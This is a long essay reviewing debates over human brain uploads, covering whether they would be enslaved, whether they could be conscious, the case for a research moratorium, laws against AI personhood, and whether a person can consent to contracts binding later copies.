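In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar proposed a link between forced labour and a shortage of workers. Where land is plentiful, peasants can farm for themselves, so a landowner has to pay them nearly everything they produce. He can make a large profit only if the state forbids them to leave. Where land is scarce, competition for it pushes wages down towards subsistence, so a landowner gains little by owning his workers. Domar used this to explain why Russia bound its peasants to the land as it expanded into thinly populated territory. Copying would make workers abundant, so Domar's hypothesis supports Hanson's argument that low wages would make slavery unprofitable.

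The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie studied more than 11,000 Bohemian serf villages in 1757 and found heavier forced labour where workers were scarcer. The ASEAN Post's *The slavery incentive* links slavery in the Americas to severe labour shortages, and argues that slavery was too profitable for legal bans to contain. But serfdom declined in western Europe even though the Black Death had made workers scarce there, which Domar acknowledged as a difficulty. The historian Alessandro Stanziani argues in *Bondage* that forced labour accompanied economic growth across Russia, Europe and the Indian Ocean region, and was not caused by a lack of people.

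Domar's theory also explains why powerful people would go to the trouble of taking away workers' freedom, but uploads might never have had any. If the law already treated their files as property, hosts would not need new laws to enslave them, and someone would have to persuade legislators to free them. Slavery could then continue even if it brought hosts little profit.

### What copying changes

Past slave owners had to capture, transport or raise every slave. Hanson notes that most slaves came from wars and that slave populations usually dwindled until another war replenished them. For most of history, interest rates were too high to make raising children as slaves worthwhile. These costs help explain why slaves were usually a minority. Copying minds would remove nearly all of these costs.

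How common slavery was in the past is weak evidence for either Hanson's view or Caplan's. Hanson accepts that copies of one enslaved upload could do every job that suited slavery, but copies of one willing free worker could fill a whole trade just as easily.

Small differences in cost could then decide who did all the work in a trade, so laws that made little difference to human workers could determine whether millions of copies were free or enslaved. A reader of *The Future of Slavery* points out that if free and enslaved uploads cost almost the same, a slight preference among customers for free labour would be enough to make slavery unprofitable. A small tax on slaveholders might do the same. But a tax on free workers, or a rule that only uploads owned as property could run on certain servers, could favour slavery instead.

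Caplan's outcome is possible, but these considerations don't make it the most likely one. It requires that hosts have legal control over uploads, that docile uploads be nearly as good as the best free ones, and that fear or loyalty be effective motivators in complex jobs. Hanson reasonably objects to the last two conditions, but his reassurance about legal control depends on protections that do not yet exist.

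### Evidence that could change either view

Caplan's prediction would look weaker if skilled workers who could not quit had done much worse under threats than under rewards. Historians could test this by comparing the Soviet prison design bureaus with free bureaus that built similar aircraft, allowing for differences in staff and equipment. The prediction would also look weaker if people who spent time talking to a convincing upload came to support legal protection for it, since his argument starts from the assumption that people would have little sympathy for uploads.

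Hanson should be less confident if psychologists found very docile people who did creative work as well as the best free workers. He complains in *Caplan Debate Status* that Caplan gave no citations for his claims about docility, but one such person who agreed to a scan might be enough to prove Caplan right. Hanson should also be less confident if employers learned to judge complex work cheaply and accurately, because they would then have less reason to reward skilled slaves rather than threaten them.

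## The case for giving uploads the same rights as other people

Caplan's slave economy would wrong nobody if he were right that uploads would feel nothing. But if an upload could suffer and make plans as its original had, a host would need a good reason to treat it worse than a human employee. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that for some artificial beings no such reason could exist. Their argument has two premises:

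1. If one being deserves more moral consideration than another, there must be a relevant difference between them that justifies this.
2. Some possible artificial beings do not differ from humans in any relevant way.

It follows that some possible artificial beings deserve about as much consideration as humans do.

Few people would reject the first premise, since without it anyone could favour one group over another for no reason. In practice, it requires anyone who wants unequal treatment to name the difference that justifies it. Campaigners against racism made the same demand, and nobody could show why skin colour should matter.

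The second premise depends on which differences are relevant. Schwitzgebel and Garza count only psychological differences, such as in the ability to reason or feel pain, and social ones, such as in parenthood or citizenship. A being's body matters only through its effects on these. They point out that two beings alike in mind and relationships have the same moral status under every influential modern secular theory, whether it looks to the ability to reason, as Kant's followers do, or to pleasure and pain, as utilitarians do. A religious believer might reply that God gave humans a higher status. Schwitzgebel and Garza answer that a god who gave one of two otherwise identical beings a higher status would be morally deficient, though this may not persuade the believer.

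If social differences such as community membership affect moral status, a society could exclude uploads and then cite that exclusion as a reason to give them fewer rights. Slave societies could have defended slavery in the same way. Schwitzgebel and Garza recognize part of this danger and call it worrying that other people's opinions of a being might affect its moral status.

### Material and origin

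Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion from two principles. Both concern a pair of beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience:

- **Substrate:** the two have the same moral status even if they consist of different materials.
- **Ontogeny:** the two have the same moral status even if they came into existence in different ways.

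Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare denying a mind equal moral status only because it runs on silicon to racism, because they think silicon and carbon matter no more in themselves than skin colour does. Most people already accept that the way a human being was created does not affect their moral status. A child conceived by in vitro fertilisation does not have a lower status, and even opponents of human cloning generally agree that a cloned baby would have the same status as any other. Likewise, an upload would not have a lower status just because a company had started it from a file.

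Schwitzgebel and Garza accept the first principle but are unsure about the second, because they think people have special duties to the beings they create. The disagreement may be small, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky also allow for such duties, comparing them to the duties parents have to their own child but not to an identical child next door.

Neither principle implies that a computer could be conscious. Someone who thinks uploads would feel nothing can accept both and still deny them rights.

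### Why uploads are the strongest case

An upload's interests would be much easier to recognise than those of an AI system designed from scratch, whose goals might be so unfamiliar that nobody could say what would harm it. If a widow named Nora were scanned successfully, her upload would remember her husband's funeral, worry about her children and expect to go to the lunch she had promised her daughter the following week. Deleting the upload would destroy the same hopes that killing Nora would.

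An upload's complaints would also be better evidence of pain than a chatbot's. A language model can describe pain convincingly because it has learned from millions of human descriptions, whereas an upload would describe pain because a model of the original person's brain had gone through the same steps that once made that person complain.

The upload could have equal rights even if it isn't Nora. In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 54% leaned towards the view that uploading would be death, and about 27% towards survival. A philosopher who thinks Nora died in the scanner can still regard the upload as a new person with her memories. The upload would then have a weaker claim to her house, but its claim to be free from torture would be just as strong.

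One objection is that uploads would be replaceable. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that engineers could make some artificial beings as unique and fragile as humans. This supports their conclusion, which is only about possible beings, but it doesn't help an upload that anyone with the file could copy. They also reply that copying may affect how bad a particular death is but is no reason to value such lives less in general, and this does apply to copyable uploads. A backup also wouldn't make torture hurt less. They mention the philosopher Christopher Grau's suggestion that copyable AI systems might have a weaker sense of self, which would make sacrificing one for another more acceptable. An upload would wake up with a human sense of self, so Grau's suggestion would not apply to it, at least at first.

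Another objection is that we owe most to our families, less to strangers and perhaps nothing to beings outside our species. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a society in which some people have artificial brains, but neither they nor their friends know it. They think lowering these people's moral status when someone found out would be a cruel mistake. In Nora's case the objection could even favour the upload, since her children might feel closer to it than to most human beings.

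### Whether an upload would feel anything

The most serious objection is that a computer might reproduce everything Nora's brain did without feeling anything, just as a computer model of a storm doesn't make anyone wet.

The philosopher John Searle made a related argument in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with an enormous rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to work out which characters to pass back. His answers seem fluent, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to produce understanding.

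Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that even Searle saw no reason in principle why a machine could not understand Chinese. Engineers might one day grow artificial brains from living cells, for instance. Their argument needs only one possible artificial being with no relevant difference from humans. But an upload would be a program on a computer, which is what Searle had in mind. Its memories and plans would be more like a human's than those of other AI systems, but his objection would still apply.

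Defenders of uploads usually rely on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. A belief, for example, typically arises from perception and combines with desires to produce action. If feelings are also defined by what they do, an accurate enough emulation would have them. In a passage Chomanski quotes, Sandberg lists functionalism among the assumptions emulation depends on, and suggests that trying to build an emulation would be a way to test them.

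Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, makes two criticisms of this foundation, the first being that a wiring diagram leaves out too much. Chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine change how neurons behave, and can switch whole circuits on or off. They affect every neuron and synapse even in the roundworm's tiny nervous system. Drugs can make a person sleepy or excited, or cause hallucinations, probably without changing the wiring.

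This is a good reason to doubt an upload made from a connectome alone, but a more detailed emulation could include the chemistry. Mandelbaum accepts that functionalists could retreat to this position, but warns that it would make emulation much harder, and perhaps unworkable if the model had to copy every molecule.

His second criticism is that functionalism may be true of beliefs but false of consciousness. He compares three theories of what makes a mental state conscious:

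| Theory | What makes a state conscious | Could an upload be conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-order thought | The person has a thought about that state | Yes |
| Global workspace | The state is available to many processes, such as speech and reasoning | Yes |
| Biological | The brain's own electrical and chemical machinery produces the state | Probably not |

The philosopher Ned Block defends the biological theory partly with an experiment in which researchers briefly show people three rows of four letters, then signal which row to report. People can name three or four letters from whichever row is signaled, but without a signal they can name only three or four of all twelve. Block infers that people consciously see all the letters but can report only a few, and therefore that being conscious cannot simply mean being available for report.

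Other researchers interpret the experiment differently. Even if Block is right, the result doesn't show that only living cells can produce experience. A computer might also have experiences that it could not report. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled out the biological theory, not that it is true.

Hanson replies in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* that two of Mandelbaum's three main claims are true but have long been known, and that the third is false. He does not dispute that people know very little about which things are conscious.

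### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995) gives the best-known reply to such doubts in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. He argues that any two systems have the same experiences if their parts affect each other in the same detailed pattern, whatever the parts are made of.

He begins by supposing that he is wrong, and that a silicon duplicate of his brain would feel nothing. Surgeons then replace his neurons with chips, one at a time. Each chip responds to signals exactly as the old neuron did, so his behaviour never changes. He is at a basketball game with a headache, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms. By the end his brain is all silicon and, on this supposition, he feels nothing. His experience must therefore have disappeared along the way, and Chalmers considers two ways this could happen:

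- **It vanishes all at once.** Replacing a single neuron would then switch off a whole field of experience. Chalmers finds this bizarre, because known laws of nature do not contain such jumps.
- **It fades gradually.** Halfway through, he would see a dull pink and feel only a twinge, while sincerely insisting that the uniforms were bright red and his head was throbbing. He would be alert and rational but wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing.

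Chalmers thinks it much more likely that the experience would not fade at all, in which case the silicon duplicate would be conscious too.

In Searle's version of the operation, the patient realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly say that he sees a red object. Chalmers answers that this horrified thought would have to occur somewhere in the brain. Every part is still doing what it did before, so there is nowhere for the new thought to occur.

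Chalmers's second thought experiment concerns the kind of experience a silicon brain would have. Surgeons install a silicon backup for part of his brain, with a switch between the two. Suppose the neurons make an apple look red and the silicon makes it look blue. Each flip of the switch would change the colour he sees, but he would not notice, because his thoughts would continue exactly as before. He finds this even harder to believe than fading experience.

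He presents these as arguments from plausibility, not as proof. If surgeons performed the operation, the patient would report that nothing had changed. But the chips would make him say so whether or not he still felt anything, so his report would give a sceptic no reason to be convinced. Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* offers a way to reject the first argument. The reply assumes that conscious brain activity has a holistic structure, meaning roughly that it belongs to the network as a whole and not to each neuron separately. Mogensen calls this reliance the greatest weakness of his reply.

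Two further steps separate Chalmers's patient from an upload. First, the argument covers only duplicates that preserve the brain's organisation in enough detail, so an emulation that left out important chemistry would not qualify. Second, each chip in the patient's head does the work of one neuron, whereas a server would simulate many neurons on the same processor. Chalmers thinks this makes no difference, and he extends his argument to a single worker who does every neuron's job in turn and keeps written records of the results. He accepts that the worker and records would together form a conscious system, but many readers will find that harder to believe than a conscious brain made of chips.

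The argument still makes it more likely that a faithful upload could feel. Someone who denies that it could must explain when the feeling would have stopped, and every available answer is strange.

### How to act under doubt

Sandberg proposes judging the treatment of an emulated animal by analogy with the real one, so if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it is also cruel to pinch an emulated mouse's tail. He told Live Science that researchers could give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave out the parts of the model that produce pain. In Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, he suggests assuming that any emulation could have the same mental processes as the thing it copies. He extends this caution to human uploads, arguing that it is better to assume they feel and deserve rights even if we doubt it.

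Whether this is good advice depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Schwitzgebel and Garza warn that if sceptics prevailed and were wrong, people might commit slavery and murder without realising it, and that if believers prevailed and were wrong, people might sacrifice human interests for things that had no interests. In their example of the second mistake, a human stranger and ASIMO, a child-sized walking robot that Honda built, fall off a ship. The robot calls for help so movingly that a passenger saves it and lets the stranger drown.

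Legally treating uploads as people who survived their scans could also lead more customers to choose a fatal scan. If uploads feel nothing, those customers would die without surviving as uploads. This risk is a reason to restrict fatal scans, but not to let hosts torture existing uploads.

A simple rule can make the comparison clearer. Protecting uploads is worthwhile if:

chance that they feel × harm prevented > chance that they do not × cost of protection

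Suppose a ban on torturing uploads would cause a net loss of 1 unit if they felt nothing, mostly from lost experiments, and a net gain of 999 units from preventing harm if they could feel. The ban would be worthwhile if there were more than a 0.1% chance that uploads could feel. Now suppose giving every upload free computing time would cause a net loss of 400 units if they felt nothing and a net gain of 600 units from preventing harm if they could feel. This would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 40%. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone could reasonably support a ban on torture while doubting that uploads should receive public money.

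Making more copies would not change these thresholds if costs and benefits rose by the same proportion. But copies that ran in the same way would probably either all be conscious or all not be, so one wrong judgment about whether they are conscious would apply to millions of them.

The rule leaves out the possibility of a being that reasons like a person but feels nothing. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether such a being would have any moral status, and note that few people have examined the question. If the ability to reason matters in itself, as Kant's followers believe, an unfeeling upload might still have some claim to respect.

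Sandberg thinks the doubt will lessen only when someone builds a human emulation and asks whether it is conscious and in pain. But the answer might be less informative than he hopes, because a faithful model of a brain would say yes for the same reason a human would, whether or not it felt anything. Mandelbaum suggests that wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an upload without feelings might have no motivation to act. If he is right, an upload that looked for work and begged to see its children would be better evidence of feeling than one that only answered questions.

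### Who would believe an upload

The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, has surveyed the public about artificial minds since 2021. In the first round of its *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, exact digital copies of human brains received an average moral concern score of 3.33, higher than some other kinds of AI. This is the survey's most direct evidence about uploads, but it measures sympathy rather than support for legal rights.

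Most of the other questions were about sentient AI in general. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) combines the 2021 round with two from 2023, covering 3,500 American adults in nationally representative samples. The researchers later published the results in a peer-reviewed paper, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025).

| Proposal | Support | Year |
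|---|---|---|
| Protect sentient AI from people who would inflict pain on it | 82% | 2021 |
| Protect it from retaliatory punishment | 76% | 2021 |
| Protect it from physical damage without its consent | 68% | 2021 |
| Give it legal rights | 38% | 2023 |
| Ban it | 69% | 2023 |

Support for protection from cruelty was about twice as high as support for legal rights. Most countries treat animals in a similar way. People can also want sentient AI banned and still want to protect any that exists.

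Real uploads might do worse than these figures suggest. The questions described AI that was already sentient, whereas an upload would first have to persuade people that it could feel. But it would also have a human past, and perhaps a family to speak for it.

Psychologists have also studied attitudes to uploading itself. In 2018 the Finnish researcher Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues reported four studies in which a total of 952 participants read about a scientist transferring his mind to a computer. People who knew more science fiction tended to approve of the transfer, while those more prone to sexual disgust tended to condemn it. But someone could condemn the scientist's decision and still think the upload deserved protection.

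Sympathy may also depend on appearances. Schwitzgebel and Garza cite evidence that even infants readily see a mind in anything with eyes that responds to them. A host could make an upload easier to ignore by giving it no face or voice, and a digital replica with Nora's face and voice might then attract more sympathy than the upload. Schwitzgebel and Garza therefore recommend designing artificial beings so that people's emotional reactions match what the beings can actually feel.

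Experts are more confident that a computer could have experiences. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about minds with roughly a human's capacity for welfare or more. The median answers were:

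- a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle;
- a 73% chance that someone will eventually create one;
- a 50% chance that one will exist by 2050, and 65% by 2100.

Participants thought brain simulations were the type of system most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected the first digital mind to be a machine learning system. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresented people who already took the subject seriously. A 90% chance that some computer could feel also doesn't mean a 90% chance that a particular upload would. But even a much lower probability would justify the ban on torture in the example above.

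The participants were less optimistic about public opinion. They expected most people to underestimate how much digital minds could suffer or enjoy. They also expected that within ten years of the first digital mind, the public would give moderate support to basic protection from harm but only limited support to full civil rights. Caviola and Saad had told them to assume the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, so public support may be stronger for an upload whose children still recognise it as their mother.

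## The case for not creating uploads, or not recognising them as persons

The surest way to prevent the abuse of uploads would be never to make any. Some philosophers want to ban or restrict research that could produce conscious machines, for the machines' sake. Others, including the sponsors of American laws against AI personhood, want to deny machines legal personhood to protect biological humans. Someone could accept either proposal and reject the other. For example, a country could ban uploading and still give full rights to an upload made illegally, just as it could ban human cloning and treat a cloned child as a person.

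### A moratorium until 2050

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody should risk adding to the total suffering in the world without very good reasons, least of all if the increase could be huge and irreversible.
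2. Conscious machines could cause such an increase, because there might one day be far more of them than people.
3. Nobody can calculate this risk, since science has no good theory of consciousness and no theory of suffering that would apply to machines as well as animals.
4. It is wrong to run a risk of this size that nobody can calculate.

Metzinger would combine the ban with research into artificial suffering, whose findings might justify lifting the ban early or extending it. He admits that this research could produce the first machine that suffers.

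Metzinger names four conditions a system would have to meet in order to suffer. It would have to be conscious, have a model of itself, have states that it wanted to end, and experience those states as simply real, unable to recognise them as products of its own processing. A machine that lacked any one of the four could not suffer, and engineers might be able to design such an AI system from scratch. But a faithful upload would meet all four if it was conscious at all, and removing one would leave a mind quite unlike the original's. Metzinger also suggests that designed machines might lack the human fear of death, which an upload would inherit.

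The argument gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, and many people would reject that. Later in the paper, Metzinger assumes that almost all human beings experience more suffering than joy over their lives. If so, even a well-treated upload of an ordinary person would probably add more suffering than joy, but the same would be true of an ordinary baby. Anyone who thinks it is acceptable to have children therefore needs another reason to forbid uploads. The best one is that the first team to run an upload would not know what it was like to be one, whereas parents know roughly what a human life is like.

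*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that Metzinger's proposal is unsound as it stands and rests on a category error common in discussions of AI. The end date also suits uploads badly, because on optimistic assumptions the first human brain emulation might come in the late 2040s, so the ban would expire at about the time it began to matter for human uploads. Until then, it would mainly stop researchers from running detailed emulations of animals such as mice. It need not stop them from mapping dead brains, because a map has no feelings.

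### Oversight instead of a ban

Basl, in *The Ethics of Creating Artificial Consciousness*, defends a milder position. He thinks there is a presumption against trying to create artificial minds with capacities like those of birds or mammals, but that researchers could overcome it. He imagines a team that injects human stem cells into the brains of guppies, hoping to get cheap animals for Parkinson's research. The team plans to keep the fish in the usual way, but if the experiment worked, the guppies might have minds much more like ours, and the usual care would no longer be good enough. A laboratory would make the same mistake if it ran an upload under rules written for data.

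Basl would let research go ahead if it was very unlikely to create a being with moral status, or if the researchers took care to find out what was good and bad for their subjects. A project might be valuable enough to justify harming them, although a utilitarian would accept this more readily than a follower of Kant. A project to upload a human could hardly meet the first condition, because its aim would be to create such a being. It might meet the second more easily than other projects, because an upload could tell the researchers what it wanted.

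Basl also complains that nobody oversees research on artificial consciousness to protect its subjects, as ethics committees do for animal experiments. Chomanski doubts that committees would help. He cites one very critical study of the boards that review research on people, and several others that found no workable way to measure how well the boards protect participants. This evidence leaves it uncertain whether the boards work, but doesn't show that they fail. A board could at least ask, before anyone started an emulation, what would happen to the emulation if it turned out to be damaged.

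### Emulations that nobody could cure

Sandberg told Live Science that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that "we have a duty to take care of". BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his reasoning that if it would be wrong to let a human in the same condition die, it would be wrong to switch off the emulation. Researchers could end up with many "patients" who used a lot of resources, taught them nothing and had no realistic chance of a cure. In Gizmodo, he points out that some might have lives not worth living, or be unable to say what they wanted. He supports research on emulation, but Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* quotes him as saying that "we don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses".

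Caring for uploads could be very expensive. If an upload needed 20,000 of today's AI chips, at a total of $40,000 an hour, keeping it running would cost about $350 million a year. A team that made ten failed uploads before a good one would owe $3.5 billion a year to care for the failed ones.

Unlike a hospital, the team could pause its patients cheaply and restart them if somebody found a cure, or leave them paused forever to avoid both the bill and the blame. Treating uploads like human patients would still allow some shutdowns, since many countries let doctors withdraw treatment from people who will never regain consciousness. The decision would be much harder if an upload was awake and distressed but could not say whether it wanted to go on. A regulator could reduce the danger by making the team set aside money for long-term care before the first run, which would also discourage it from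 starting too early.

### Whether a ban would work

Chomanski opposes an outright ban because it would give up any benefits of uploads and could leave the work to unscrupulous people on a black market. The seriousness of the black-market danger depends on what an upload would cost to run. While defending his scheme for protecting uploads, Chomanski notes that emulation would probably take so much money and staff that it would be hard to keep secret. An illegal laboratory could not easily hide 20,000 chips, but if better methods cut the number to 20, they would fit in one server cabinet.

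The history of human cloning and gene editing offers some evidence of how well a ban on uploading would work. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody has produced proof of a cloned human, and many countries forbid the attempt. But in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, despite a broad scientific consensus against doing so, and he went to prison for it. A ban on uploading would probably stop most laboratories, but the few that carried on would be unlikely to take good care of their uploads.

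Hanson argues that delay would make the arrival of uploads more unequal and more sudden. He expects some country to develop them eventually unless a world government or very strong treaties prevent it. Computers would get cheaper in the meantime, so the first uploads could run fast and copy themselves cheaply. Copies of the first few dozen people might then fill nearly every job before anyone else could compete. An abrupt change would also increase the risk of war and unrest.

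If voters insisted on doing something, Hanson would rather tax uploads and copies and give the money to people made worse off by their arrival. He concedes in a footnote that, if each copy is counted separately, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. He also advises against especially heavy taxes and against treating uploads as property, because segregated classes are more likely to rebel than groups that live and trade with everyone else.

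He doesn't answer Metzinger, since a richer world could also contain more suffering. Most of the wealth he expects would appear only if uploads could do some work at least as cheaply as AI systems, which now looks unlikely. He also doesn't consider that delay would let legislators settle the legal position of uploads before any business depended on owning them. That is a good reason to pause the running of human emulations until such laws are in place, whatever year that is, but a much weaker reason to ban brain research.

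### Reserving personhood for humans

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" who would have to pay for any damage they caused. Critics replied that the law exists to serve the people it already recognises, so it should not add new legal persons without a compelling moral reason or a clear practical benefit. They feared that people harmed by a robot could win in court and collect nothing because the robot had no money, and that nobody could hold some robots with plenty of money to account. In 2020 the Parliament opposed legal personality for AI systems.

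The critics were writing about purely synthetic machines, which they saw no moral reason to recognise as persons. An upload that could suffer would provide such a reason, and it could fear a fine or a prison sentence as a human does. The critics also pointed out that the law can grant some of a legal person's rights and duties without the rest, so a legislature could forbid hosts to torture uploads without letting uploads vote or run companies.

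Yampolskiy (2018) argues in *Human Indignity* that AI personhood would degrade human beings. He says people might obtain it for a program through company law, which sets no minimum level of intelligence, so a few lines of code could gain freedoms that some governments deny their citizens. He mentions the outrage when Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a robot named Sophia while women there could not drive. This objection fails for uploads because an upload would have a human mind, and the Saudi case is a stronger reason to give women more rights than to deny rights to anyone else.

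Yampolskiy also worries about companies run by AI systems that have no sympathy for anyone and nothing to fear from the police. He mentions uploads only in passing, as one of many things that might control a company, and an upload would at least start with human sympathies. But some of his concerns do apply to uploads. Copies could outvote biological humans, which is a reason to change the voting rules. An upload that never died could also save for a very long time. Yampolskiy calculates that $1 million invested for 150 years at past rates of return would grow to $1.6 trillion. He thinks no legislature would limit such fortunes, though many already tax wealth or inheritance. Even if he is right, that would not justify letting hosts torture uploads.

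American legislators who oppose AI personhood have mostly talked about blame. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, wants to stop companies from shifting blame for accidents onto their AI systems, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*. Thaddeus Claggett, the sponsor in Ohio, says in Route Fifty's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) that courts must blame the human and not "some machine that somebody hid behind". The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) offers a model bill based on the same concern, and complains that developers already deny that product liability laws apply to their models.

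The worry that companies would use legal personhood to escape liability is reasonable when a company designs and sells a machine, then blames it for an accident. It is much weaker for uploads, because employers already have to pay for most of the harm their employees do at work, even though every employee is a legal person. A company might try to avoid paying by calling its uploads independent contractors, as some companies do with human drivers, but nobody proposes to solve that problem by declaring that drivers are not persons.

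Claggett also wants to keep humans firmly in control of machines, Fox News reports. Maynard says in Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* that AI is a man-made tool and should have no more rights than a hammer. An upload would not be a tool in this sense, because nobody would have designed its mind for a purpose. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* reports that many sponsors also give religious reasons. These could apply to uploads, since a believer might hold that a scan cannot copy a soul. But many believers think it is wrong to torture animals, whether or not they think animals have souls.

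### If somebody made an upload anyway

Refusing uploads personhood would not stop anyone from making them. It might even encourage some people, because a host could own the workers it made. An upload would be worst off under a law that banned its creation and denied it personhood. Police who found it in an illegal laboratory could treat it as contraband and delete it, whereas they would have to rescue it if the law recognised it as a person.

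Legislators could deal with liability without putting uploads in this position, by requiring companies to pay for harm done by their software and leaving personhood out of the law. The Regulatory Review suggests another compromise, in which Oklahoma's ban would have expired after ten years unless legislators renewed it. A ban passed in 2026 would have come up for renewal in 2036, probably well before anyone could make a human upload, so legislators would have had to reconsider the ban before it could hurt one.

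### Whether a welfare law would be enough

A legislature could also protect uploads from cruelty without making them persons, as it does with animals. The main American example, the Animal Welfare Act of 1966, sets standards for the care of many laboratory animals but excludes animals raised for food and the rats and mice that researchers use most. The first detailed emulation of a mammal's brain would probably be of a mouse, so extending the Act to emulations on the same terms as living members of their species would not protect it. Legislators might likewise exempt the uploads that did the most profitable work.

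Chomanski cites legal scholars who find the Animal Welfare Act poorly enforced, and another who thinks it does animals more harm than good. In 2014 the inspector general of the Department of Agriculture, which enforces the Act, reported that the department had set fines an average of 86% below the legal maximum. Private citizens cannot sue a laboratory for breaking the Act. Unlike a laboratory animal, an upload could tell an inspector what its host had done. But the host could reset the upload before the inspection so that it remembered no mistreatment, or show the inspector a happier copy instead.

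Even if well enforced, the Act allows researchers to cause pain without relief if they can show that the experiment requires it, and to kill the animals afterwards. A host under similar rules could keep an upload comfortable but still copy it without asking and painlessly delete it once it was no longer useful.

These rules would suit emulated animals better than emulated people. A mouse has no use for the right to sign a contract. A badly damaged human upload might not be able to use that right either, but young children and severely disabled adults are legal persons, and guardians make decisions for them. A court could appoint a guardian for the upload too. An upload with a healthy adult mind could complain of torture under a cruelty law, but the host could still refuse to let it leave.

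## Whether a person can consent on behalf of later copies

A host that refused to let an upload leave might point to a contract. Suppose Ruth, a tax accountant, agrees that a company may scan her brain, run copies of her and keep each copy at work for ten years. In return, the company pays her daughter $200,000. Ruth dies in the scan. A hundred copies then wake up, and each remembers reading and signing the contract. In the third year one of them wants to stop, and the company replies that she promised, which is true only if she is the same person as Ruth.

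### Whether the copy is the person who signed

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a machine that destroys his body on Earth, records the state of every cell and builds an exact replica on Mars. The replica remembers pressing the button and has the same shaving cut on his lip. Some readers think Parfit has travelled to Mars, and others think he has died.

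In a second version, which he calls the Branch-Line Case, a new scanner leaves him alive on Earth but damages his heart, so he will die within days. He talks to his replica over a video link, and the replica promises to look after his wife and children and finish his book. They are clearly two people, since if one pinches himself, the other feels nothing.

Parfit distinguishes being exactly alike from being one and the same. Two white billiard balls can be exactly alike, but they are still two balls. Ruth's hundred copies would all be exactly like her when they woke, but they could not all be her, because identity is a one-one relation (Parfit, 1993). If the first and second copies were both Ruth, they would be the same person as each other, yet one could be asleep while the other argued with her manager. Nobody would have a good reason to pick one of the hundred as the real Ruth, so the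 natural conclusion is that each is a new person with Ruth's memories.

An idea that Parfit considers in an early paper would avoid this conclusion. It is that the two people who result from a division are really one person, with two bodies and a divided mind. On that view every copy is Ruth, and by signing once she has committed herself to a thousand years of work. If the contract had specified only "ten years", not ten years for each copy, the hundred copies would together have finished in about five weeks.

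Parfit doubts that such questions always have answers. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, he imagines surgeons replacing some percentage of his cells with exact duplicates. He survives if they replace none, but many people think he doesn't if they replace them all. Yet it is hard to believe that he stops existing at some exact percentage, and no experiment could find it, because the patient would always believe he was Parfit. He concludes that we could know everything that happened and still have no answer to whether the patient was him.

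On Parfit's view, what matters is how strongly memories, intentions and character connect one person to another, which is a matter of degree. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) argues that past commitments may bind someone less as these connections weaken. A copy of Ruth would then have the strongest duty to keep the promise on her first morning, and that duty would weaken each year. If the company ran her at five times human speed for ten calendar years, she would live through fifty years of work and might end up with little in common with the woman who signed.

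A judge who had to decide whether the copy was Ruth might therefore be looking for a fact that doesn't exist. A better rule would give the right result whichever way the judge decided.

### If the copy is Ruth

If the copy is Ruth, she should have the rights that Ruth would have had without the scan. A human accountant who walked out of a ten-year contract might have to pay damages, but American and English courts do not order employees to go on working. In California, employers cannot enforce a personal services contract against an employee for more than seven years.

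The company might answer that Ruth deliberately gave up the right to leave. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody should be able to do this. Society lets people make their own choices because it values their freedom. Someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all his later freedom, so that reason no longer supports respecting the sale. Mill added that people should perhaps have some freedom to withdraw from every contract except those about money. *How should we treat our future selves?* argues similarly that people have a duty to themselves not to destroy their later selves' ability to act on whatever principles they then hold.

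Some libertarians disagree. Robert Nozick wrote in 1974 that a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery. The economist Walter Block imagines a father who can pay for his sick child's treatment only by selling himself to a rich man. If the law forbids the sale, the child dies. Ruth's case is similar, since the company would pay her daughter much less for a promise that the copies could break. Her term is also limited, and soldiers give up the right to resign for years at a time.

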